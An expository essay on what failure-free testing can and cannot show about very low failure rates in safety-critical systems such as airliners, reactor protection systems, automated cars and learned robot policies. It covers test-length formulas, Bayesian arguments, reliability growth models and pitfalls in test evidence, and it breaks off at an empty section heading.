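# Demonstrating Very Low Failure Rates: What Testing Can and Cannot Show

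## Failure-rate targets and what it means to demonstrate them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor, or the software that drives an automated car. Engineers and regulators set numerical targets for how often such systems may fail, and some of these targets allow at most one failure in a billion hours of use. A maker can build a system that meets such a target and still have no way to show that it does before people start to depend on it.

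Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if engineers achieved ultra-high dependability through the best design practice, "we would not know of our achievement" until the product had gone through a very great deal of operational use. They accepted that very reliable products exist. The Bell system's telephone switches in the US reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence for this came afterwards, from the records of many switches in service.

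In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) made the same distinction between what engineers can achieve and what anyone can establish before deployment. He noted that the service records of several civil aircraft eventually supported the claims their makers had made in advance, but that engineers he considered no less competent got the Ariane V rocket wrong. An outsider relying only on the engineers' confidence could not have told the two cases apart beforehand.

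So a regulator wants more than confidence, and makers set out their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The most direct evidence is a *failure-free test*, one that ends with no failures. Because this is the best possible result, it needs the least exposure to support a given claim. Where even that would take too long, regulators often accept *design assurance* instead, which is evidence about how people specified, built, reviewed and verified the system.

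### The terms and their units

A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or an episode. A fleet with two failures in ten million hours has an observed failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Rates suit systems that operate continuously, like flight controls.

Other systems sit idle until something else goes wrong. The natural measure for these is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. A reactor shutdown system that would fail on one demand in 10,000 has a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-4}$. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands per year gives a yearly failure rate. With one demand a year, the system would fail to shut down the reactor about once in 10,000 years of plant operation. With ten demands a year, it would fail about once in 1,000 years, even though its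 probability of failure on demand is the same.

The choice of unit can make a design look safer than it is. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers normally calculate an hourly failure rate by dividing the probability of a failure during a typical flight by the length of that flight. Suppose a fault can occur only at landing, and does so once in 400 million landings. If flights last two and a half hours, the rate is one failure in a billion hours. If they last ten hours, the rate for the same equipment falls to one in four billion, although each landing is just as dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and suggested that a requirement per flight might make more sense than one per hour. They had a similar concern about air traffic control, where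 one US system had a limit of about three seconds of downtime a year. A yearly total doesn't distinguish rare, long outages from frequent, short ones, which are probably more dangerous.

An *operational profile* is the range of conditions in which a system is used, with the frequency of each. For a delivery van, it might be 70% dry daylight, 20% darkness, 9% rain and 1% snow. A failure rate is incomplete without an operational profile because of how software fails.

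The *confidence level* is the term people most often misread. 95% confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. For example, a shutdown system that fails on an average of one demand in ten has a little less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 demands without failing ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). If a system does get through 29, its maker can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in ten.

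The 95% confidence level describes how good the test is at catching bad systems. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound. Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on automated vehicles, that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the bound or does not, so statisticians speak of confidence rather than probability. Calculating the probability that the system meets its target also requires a *prior confidence*, which is the probability, justified by evidence from before the test, that the system already met it. Such evidence could be a run of closely similar products from the same maker that all met their targets.

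### The targets

The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the original requirement for the software-based protection system allowed one failure in 10,000 demands, though the assessors eventually supported a weaker claim. Automated cars have no single official target, so Kalra and Paddock compared them with American drivers, whose record in 2013 was 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

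The table converts these to hours by assuming one demand a year on the reactor system and an average road speed of 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assume for a test fleet. Neither assumption is in the original figures. The table also includes the strictest requirement that Littlewood and Strigini mention.

| System | Figure as stated | Approximate rate per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
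| Processor for urban trains | 1 failure in a trillion hours | $10^{-12}$ | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion flight hours | $10^{-9}$ | FAA |
| Reactor protection, Sizewell B, as first required | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | $10^{-8}$ | Littlewood |
| US human drivers, 2013 | 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | Kalra and Paddock |

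The driver figure is a measured average over all sorts of drivers and roads, while the other rows are requirements. The driver figure counts deaths, so a crash that kills three people counts three times. The aircraft figure applies to one failure condition among many, so comparing it with the road figure makes it look stricter than it is.

The 2013 road fatality rate remains a fair benchmark because the rate has not moved far since. It rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 for the same months of 2025.

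In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. The train, aircraft and reactor rows fall below that threshold, and the figure for drivers is slightly above it. The threshold is a convention, though, and in the practical sense a target calls for *ultra-high reliability* when failure-free testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate it. The figure for drivers also meets this definition, since Kalra and Paddock found that test driving before release could not establish it.

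### Why anyone asks for one in a billion

A limit of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, can seem arbitrary for a single aircraft but makes sense for a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini considered 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. If each aircraft flies around 3,300 hours a year, or nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates about 100 million hours. At one failure in a billion hours, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or roughly 10%.

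That is for a single failure condition, and an airliner has many. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, sets a target for the whole aircraft that system failures should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours. Dividing that among an assumed hundred or so catastrophic failure conditions leaves one in a billion flight hours for each. If all hundred were exactly at their limits, the fleet of 1,000 would have about ten such accidents in its 30 years. A limit ten times looser would allow about a hundred, or more than three a year, so the target is hardly extravagant.

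Road deaths follow the same arithmetic. At the 2013 average death rate, a person driving 10,000 miles a year would see about one death for every 9,000 years of driving. Americans together drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so tens of thousands of people die each year.

Littlewood and Strigini took seriously the objection that a requirement nobody can check is of little use in deciding whether to accept a product, and helps more in future litigation than in protecting passengers. They answered that the figure for a computer usually comes from a risk assessment of the aircraft or plant around it. If nobody can show that the computer meets its figure, some figure for the aircraft or plant is also unsupported, and dropping the computer's requirement would only conceal this. I think their answer holds wherever the risk assessment is real, but is weaker where a designer copied the number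 from an older product.

Not every system needs a strict target. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. The right target depends on what the system replaces and how much it will be used.

### Design faults and physical wear

Hardware parts such as bearings, relays and solder joints wear out or break, and engineers have extensive records of how long they last. Engineers can use those records to calculate how reliable an assembly will be, and can add spare parts until the calculated reliability is high enough. They can also build in a margin. For example, a beam that holds under twice the expected load will very probably hold under the expected load.

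Software has none of these advantages. It fails because of *design faults*, which are mistakes in the specification, design or code that are present in every copy from the first day. Butler and Finelli write that, in this respect, software reliability is meaningless, because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The randomness comes from the program's environment, which supplies an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and the program fails when one of them triggers a fault.

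Their model of this is short. Let $p$ be the probability that any one input causes a failure, and let $K$ be the number of inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

which is just how a component with a constant failure rate of $Kp$ per hour would behave. The numbers get small quickly. A flight-control program might process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, $p$ must be no more than about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. The model assumes that $p$ stays constant over time, and Butler and Finelli note that the analysis gets harder if it does not.

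Because $p$ is the combined frequency, in use, of all the inputs that trigger a fault, it depends on the program's environment as well as the program itself. Suppose a program fails only on one combination of sensor readings, which turns up once in a billion inputs on one route and once in a million on another. The same program then has a failure rate a thousand times higher on the second route. Any claim about a failure rate therefore has to include the operational profile.

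Engineers often call failures caused by design faults "systematic", as opposed to the "random" failures of hardware. Littlewood thought this terminology very misleading because it suggests that one can deal with design faults by logic alone, without probability. The mechanism is deterministic, in that the program will fail again if exactly the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows when they will.

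Some software faults take a very long time to show up. Littlewood reproduces data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Those in the most conspicuous class would each show up about every 19 months, and they made up around 1% of the faults or less. Testers mostly find the conspicuous faults, and a program can contain many of the others and run for years without failing.

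The idea of a safety margin does not apply to software either. A program that works at two settings may fail at one in between, and there is usually no single stress, like load on a beam, that a tester can increase to make it fail sooner. Redundancy also protects less, because two copies of one program will fail on the same input at the same moment, whereas two worn pumps will usually break at different times. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several redundant parts fail together for one shared reason. Building the same function in hardware does not avoid these problems if the function is complex, since Littlewood and Strigini attribute the faults to the complexity, and a circuit that does as much as the program may be just as hard to validate.

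A *learned policy* is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training instead of being written by hand, such as a neural network that steers a delivery robot. Once training stops, the situations it handles badly are fixed, as with other software, and it fails when it meets one. It offers less to inspect than hand-written software, and retraining produces a different policy with a different failure rate. Developers can state a safety requirement for it as a *cost budget*, an upper limit on the policy's expected safety cost, usually per episode (one run of the task from start to finish). If an unsafe episode costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, the expected cost is the probability that an episode is unsafe, and a budget of $10^{-6}$ allows an average of one unsafe episode in a million. At that rate, robots running 10,000 episodes a day would have an unsafe one about every hundred days.

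## Calculating how much failure-free testing a target needs

The length of a failure-free test depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out and the confidence level. A short formula connects the three, and most well-known results about the limits of testing follow from it.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier demands. It gets through one demand with probability $1-p$, through two with probability $(1-p)^2$, and through $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. For confidence $C$ that the true probability is no higher than $p$, the chance of getting through all $n$ must be at most $1-C$:

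$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C$$

Anything worse than $p$ would survive even less often, so checking $p$ itself is enough. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95% confidence, it gives 30 demands instead of the exact 29 for $p = 0.1$, and 2,996 instead of 2,995 for $p = 0.001$. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is 3.00 and $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.61, a tester needs about $3/p$ failure-free demands for 95% confidence and $4.6/p$ for 99%. For a system that runs continuously with failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of running $t$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the same steps give $3/\lambda$ and $4.6/\lambda$ hours.

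The required test length depends much more on the target failure rate than on the confidence level. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% lengthens the test by about half, while a target ten times stricter makes it ten times longer. Even 50% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours would require 693 million hours of failure-free testing.

The test is quite practical for modest targets. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that offered to show its regulator that a reactor's software-based protection system failed on no more than one demand in 1,000. The company had a simulator that could produce sensor readings with the same statistics as real emergencies, and everyone agreed on how to tell whether the system had responded correctly. The plan was to run 5,000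 demands without a failure, which is more than the 4,603 the formula gives for 99% confidence. The results would be extra evidence, because the licence itself rested on qualitative arguments.

The formula applies whether testing is measured in miles, as in the large figures for automated vehicles, or in episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one episode in a million is unsafe takes three million episodes without an unsafe one. A fleet of robots running 10,000 episodes a day would complete them in 300 days, if nobody retrained the policy during that time.

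### From hours to years

The table gives the failure-free test hours required for each target, followed by the calendar time required at 95% confidence with one, 100 and 10,000 copies running continuously.

| Failure rate per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | One copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
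| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days | 3 hours |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 years | 34 years | 4 months |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 years | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years | 34 years |

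*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples for the safety levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote it partly to stop developers from putting whatever operating hours they had logged into the formula. The formula holds only if the tester detects every failure and the test has exactly the same operational profile as future use.

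Dividing the hours among copies also relies on assumptions. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats one tool running for 1,000 hours as equivalent to ten tools running for 100 hours each, assuming the failure rate is constant. With software, the copies also have to receive different inputs, because ten thousand copies processing the same recorded flight test only that flight. And if a fault appears only after a program has been running for a week, perhaps because a counter fills up, no number of copies will reveal it in 18 minutes.

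### When the test has failures

A test can allow for a few failures if it runs for longer. If a system with failure rate $\lambda$ runs for $t$ hours, the expected number of failures is $m = \lambda t$, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing $r$ or fewer:

$$e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2!} + \dots + \frac{m^r}{r!}\right)$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $m$ gives the multiplier for 95% confidence. NIST lists 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. A claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires a test of 4.74 billion hours if one failure occurs, and 7.75 billion hours if three occur.

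The longer test is worth accepting because a failure-free one rejects many good systems. At 95% confidence, a system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing the failure-free test, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has about a 75% chance. Allowing three failures raises those chances to 46% and 99%. NIST recommends allowing as many failures as the schedule permits, because short tests are unfair to the supplier.

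This matters to anyone planning a failure-free test. For a 95% chance of passing it, a system needs a true failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit. A maker who expects only just to meet the target should expect to fail the test 19 times out of 20. (Repairing the program after a failure complicates matters further, since the hours before the repair belong to a different program.)

### Butler and Finelli's life test

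Butler and Finelli approached the problem from the side of traditional life testing, in which engineers run a number of specimens until a chosen number of them have failed. If each specimen lasts $\mu$ hours on average, and the engineers run $n$ of them and replace any that fail, the expected time until the $r$-th failure is

$$D = \mu \frac{r}{n}$$

Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in ten billion hours, so $\mu$ is $10^{10}$ hours. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With ten copies it would take 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. They remark that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

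A test that stops at one failure is also unreliable. Butler and Finelli found that if such a test rejects a good system no more than 5% of the time, it has a more than 50% chance of accepting a system ten times worse than required. Stopping at three failures instead reduced that chance to about 1%, but lengthened the test to 342 years with 10,000 copies.

The failure-free formula also gives 342 years for this target at 95% confidence, but the match is a coincidence. The life test takes three times the average lifetime because it waits for three failures, and the failure-free test does so because $-\ln 0.05$ happens to be 3.00. Still, the two different designs both show that the total testing time, added up across all copies, has to be on the order of the average time between failures, whether the tester waits for failures or hopes to see none.

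### Systems that can be tested faster than they are used

There is one kind of system for which the calculation comes out much better. If a system receives $K$ inputs per hour and its permitted chance of failure over a mission of $t$ hours is $P$, each input may fail with a probability of about $P/Kt$. When testing one input takes $R$ hours, the expected time to find a failure is

$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}$$

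When a mission has few inputs, each can have a larger share of the permitted risk, and the tester can skip the idle time between them. Butler and Finelli calculated the effect for the same ten-hour mission and one-in-a-billion limit, assuming each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
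| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not expect this to help much with the systems they cared about. The tester cannot reduce the number of inputs that a flight-control computer needs. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second is optimistic. Someone or something also has to check that each answer is right.

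Ladkin's 2016 slides have the same title as the earlier paper, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. They list reactor shutdown systems as a case where statistical evaluation works, provided the requirement is around one failure in 1,000 demands. Real demands on such a system arise less than once a year, so waiting for 4,603 of them would take more than 4,600 years. Simulating that many would take 32 days at ten minutes each. Ladkin lists airliner flight control as a case where the method does not work, because collecting the evidence would take the operating lifetime of a whole fleet.

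### Littlewood and Strigini's even chance

A Bayesian statistician describes uncertainty about the failure rate with a probability distribution instead of a confidence level. The distribution before the test is called the prior, and the test results update it. Littlewood and Strigini preferred this approach because it gives the probability that the system will keep working, which is what its users want to know.

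They began with an observer who knows nothing about the system and gives every possible failure rate $\lambda$ equal weight. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives $t_0$ hours of testing with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so after a clean test the observer multiplies the weight on each rate by that factor. High rates lose most of their weight, and low ones keep nearly all of it. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving $t$ more hours is then the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that density:

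$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Before giving a program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer must see it run that long without failing.

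By the same formula, a system needs ten billion failure-free hours to meet Butler and Finelli's target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the next ten-hour flight. For a 90% chance that a fleet will get through 100 million hours (roughly 1,000 aircraft for 30 years) with no failure, the system needs 900 million failure-free hours, nine times the fleet's lifetime flying hours.

It is easy to mistake confidence in a bound for this kind of prediction. Littlewood and Wright calculated how many future demands the reactor system had a 99% chance of surviving, given 99% confidence in a bound of one failure per 1,000 demands. The answer was only 46. A book chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, makes this mistake when it says that nearly 500,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that software will run for 100,000 hours without failing. Such a test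 gives 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours. By the formula above, the chance of surviving the next 100,000 hours is about 82%, and raising it to 99% would take 9.9 million failure-free hours.

### Why a different statistical method doesn't help

The prior gives equal weight to every failure rate, however high. This is a strange way to represent ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was rather unrealistic. They chose it partly because a common alternative, with weights proportional to $1/\lambda$, produces probabilities that add up to infinity instead of one when the test has no failures.

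Still, the Bayesian and classical approaches require tests of about the same length. Littlewood and Wright proved that with the equal-weight prior, the Bayesian calculation requires exactly as many hours as the classical one for the same bound and confidence. When the test is measured in demands, the Bayesian calculation requires one fewer, 4,602 instead of 4,603.

Bayesian and classical statisticians do disagree in other cases. Suppose a tester plans a failure-free test of three billion hours, sees one failure, and continues to 4.74 billion hours without another. To a Bayesian with the equal-weight prior, this result is as good as if the tester had planned to allow one failure from the start. A classical statistician would object that the system had two ways to pass, which raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6% for a system with a true rate of exactly one failure in a billion hours.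 That difference is worth arguing about, but it is much smaller than the gap between a feasible test and a billion hours.

This is because both schools use the same quantity, the probability of the observed result under each possible failure rate. A system that fails once in a million hours would complete 1,000 hours of testing without failure 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.9999% for a system that fails once in a billion hours. The result is therefore only about 1.001 times as likely from the better system, a difference too small for any statistical method to justify preferring one over the other.

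A strong prior, supported by its own evidence, can make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer could conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had believed nearly that before the test began.

### What the argument proves

The argument applies to black-box evidence, which comes from running a system and checking its outputs without looking inside. A feasible amount of this evidence cannot, on its own, establish that a system has a very low failure rate, even if it does. For example, a failure-free test of 1,000 hours supports an upper bound of about three failures per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, but the true rate might be close to that bound or a million times lower.

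Analysing a program's code can considerably reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random testing with automated proof. In one of its examples, inputs below 50 make up 99.43% of use, and a single call to a solver proves that the program handles all of them correctly. Testing then only has to cover the other 0.57%, where each run is 176 times as informative as one drawn from the full range. A claim of at most one failure in a million inputs at 95% confidence would therefore need about 17,000 runs instead of three million. The software only handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and a known input distribution, so it is far from being able to certify an airliner. But the example shows that the limit comes from relying on testing alone, and that adding other evidence, such as proof, can change it.

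Butler and Finelli were less hopeful about that. They pointed out that experiments cannot show which design methods produce ultra-reliable systems, because comparing the methods would require measuring the same tiny failure rates. They thought engineers had to either relax the requirements to a level that tests could reach or give up on measuring compliance by experiment, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing."

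Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, considered their basic message still valid but objected to how people had used it. They had shown how much testing each claim needed and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. Many readers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit on what anyone could claim, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They called it absurd to apply one limit to every system, from a few lines of reactor code to air traffic control.

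Others had used the argument to defend existing certification practice, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours because nobody can provide it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. If the evidence before deployment gives only limited confidence, they wanted the assessment to state how limited it is, so that people could decide openly whether to accept the risk. Some critics thought that putting probabilities on design faults wasted effort and invited self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini replied that these critics also had to argue that their preferred practices made accidents rarer, which is itself a claim about probability.

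They did find that faster and cheaper computers had made it possible to run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the target hardware. But requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of one proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. At ten minutes per simulated demand, the failure-free test needed for 95% confidence would take 57,000 years on one machine, or nearly six years on 10,000. They added that as tests get longer, other doubts come to matter more than the number of runs, such as whether the test equipment feeds the program the right inputs and whether the *test oracle*, the means of judging each output, would detect a failure. Running a test for longer will not reveal a kind of failure that the oracle cannot detect.

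## Checking that a test supports the claim

The zero-failure formula assumes a sound test. Three million episodes without an unsafe one support a claimed failure rate of one in a million only if they were like the episodes the system will handle in use and someone would have noticed an unsafe one. Errors from unrepresentative episodes or missed failures can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty the formula covers, so an assessor has to look for them before accepting the number.

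### Did the test conditions match the operational profile?

The formula applies only when a random process generates test cases with the same probabilities as in actual use, which *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) calls statistical testing. The manual, written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, also allows testers to pick cases by hand, for example when an inspection has raised doubts about one part of the code. But testers should leave those cases out of the count or, to be cautious, count only the ones that fail.

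Test cases need to match how often conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that handles hospital patients, of whom 45% are male and 10% are pregnant. A generator that chooses sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men. Similarly, a generator for a delivery robot that chooses weather and time of day independently could produce too little snow at night.

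The lower the target failure probability, the more accurate the test profile has to be. If the real profile differs from the test profile in a fraction $\delta$ of cases, the true probability of failure can be higher than the tested one by as much as $\delta$. Suppose icy ramps turn up once in 10,000 episodes, the robot fails on one in ten of them, and the test includes none. The test then misses a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, which is 1% of a target of $10^{-3}$ but ten times a target of $10^{-6}$.

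A profile can also average over sites that differ. A manufacturer can use an average profile to estimate how many failures to expect across all its customers, but a regulator licensing one dangerous plant needs a test that uses that plant's own profile.

### Did one unchanged version run throughout?

If a program fails 900 hours into a 3,000-hour test and is repaired, the assessor should count only the hours since the repair. The repair may have introduced a new fault, and nothing limits how often that fault will cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair that does nothing is easy to model statistically, but one that adds a fault is much harder. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair, which in effect restarts the test. Strigini and Littlewood report that some nuclear assessors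 restart the count after every change, however small.

The case for restarting the test is even stronger for a learned policy, because retraining can change what the policy does in any situation, while a repair to hand-written code leaves most of the code alone. Evidence about the old version can still count towards the new one, but only if there are separate grounds to believe that the new one is no worse.

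### Why reliability growth models do not rescue the count

When a program is plainly improving, a *reliability growth model* is meant to make use of the earlier test hours rather than discard them. It fits a trend to the times between successive failures and extrapolates it to estimate the current failure rate, including the effect of the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini thought such models could often give accurate predictions for modest targets, provided the tests matched real use.

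The same does not hold for stricter targets. The table shows their analysis of a command and control system whose testers repaired a fault after each failure. Times are in seconds of processor time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

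After 130 failures and nearly 21 hours of running, the program would still fail about every 18 minutes. Between the first row and the last, test time grew almost twelvefold, while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, reaching a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours would take about 12,000 years of processor time.

The returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. A better model would not change this, because the record of failures contains too little information about the faults that remain.

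Butler and Finelli calculated what the approach would take for their flight-control target, a failure probability of at most $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. They took their data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of these, called A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gives

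$$p_k = e^{0.2358 - 1.415k}$$

for the failure probability after $k$ repairs, so each repair makes failures about four times rarer. On this line, testers have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicts that the program meets its target. The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

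A failure-free test of one copy would take 3.4 million years for the same target at 95% confidence. The growth model would take about a tenth as long, which is still far too long to be practical, and it assumes that a line through six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli found that even for a slow system that receives one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times real speed, finding the last bug that must be removed from A1 would take 42 years.

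### Would the tester have noticed every failure?

If a test oracle detects a fraction $d$ of failures and misses the rest at random, $n$ demands with no detected failures support a bound of $3/(dn)$ at 95% confidence instead of $3/n$. An oracle that detects 90% of failures therefore requires only 11% more demands to support the same bound. But oracles rarely miss failures at random. One that checks only whether a delivery robot hits anything will never detect that the robot has blocked a fire exit, so $d$ is zero for that kind of failure.

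Service records are harder to check than tests because one failure can mask another. Ladkin and Littlewood require the record to include the masked failures. Safety monitors add another difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses automated cars in which a monitor watches the main driving software and either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their simulation.

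### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Some logs record every time the monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad asked whether an assessor could safely make up for this missing information by reasoning cautiously.

They used *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in the claim. In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor's rate of wrong decisions is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per decision, and needs 95% confidence in a slightly looser bound. As long as the monitor has no failures, whether the log records failure types makes no difference.

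Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for the required confidence, and then fails once. The table shows how many more correct decisions it then needs to restore 95% confidence.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | About 10 billion |
| The type, and that each type has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$ | About 10 trillion |
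| The type, but with no such minimum for each type | No number is enough |

If 10,000 cars ran continuously and each made ten decisions a second, they would make 10 billion decisions in a little over a day and 10 trillion in about three years.

The difference arises because a sceptic has a stronger argument when the type of failure is known. Suppose the monitor missed a danger. The sceptic can suggest that almost all the failures of a monitor good enough to meet its target would be false alarms, and that it would miss a danger only once in $10^{15}$ decisions. If so, the missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not good enough. When the log records only "one failure", the sceptic cannot argue this way, because even a good monitor will occasionally fail.

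The cautious calculation therefore finds the worst case only for the data entered. For logs that don't record failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split between the types and using the lowest result. Their targets are illustrative and do not come from any vehicle's safety requirements. However, the gap does not depend much on the extreme minimum of $10^{-15}$. By their formulas, raising it to $10^{-12}$ would still leave nearly six trillion decisions to make.

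### Were the trials independent?

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 episodes without failing, 100 on each of 30 days. If its failures depend on the weather, and the weather stays the same all day, the test is closer to 30 trials than 3,000. It may then support only the claim that failures occur on at most about one day in ten, rather than in at most one episode in 1,000.

Strigini and Littlewood list several ways one failure can make another more likely. The first failure may corrupt data the program keeps in memory, or it may happen because the computer is overloaded and will stay overloaded for a while. In control software, inputs change gradually, so a program that receives inputs it handles badly will probably still be receiving similar ones a moment later. If an assessor treats linked test runs as independent, the estimated failure probability will be too low.

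Resetting the program before each run breaks some of these links, but it can also make the test unrealistic. A telephone switch that has just restarted has none of the calls in progress or billing records it would normally hold. Strigini and Littlewood usually solve this by choosing longer runs. If a spacecraft's control program has to work without failure for a whole mission phase, one run should cover that phase.

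Salako and Muhammad also examined an assessor who is unsure whether the monitor's decisions are independent. In their model, the chance of a wrong decision could depend on whether the previous one was right. As correct decisions accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the monitor was reliable, or that it had met a long stretch of easy conditions. The fall began later if the assessor started out more confident that the decisions were independent.

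### Did the tester fix the stopping rule beforehand?

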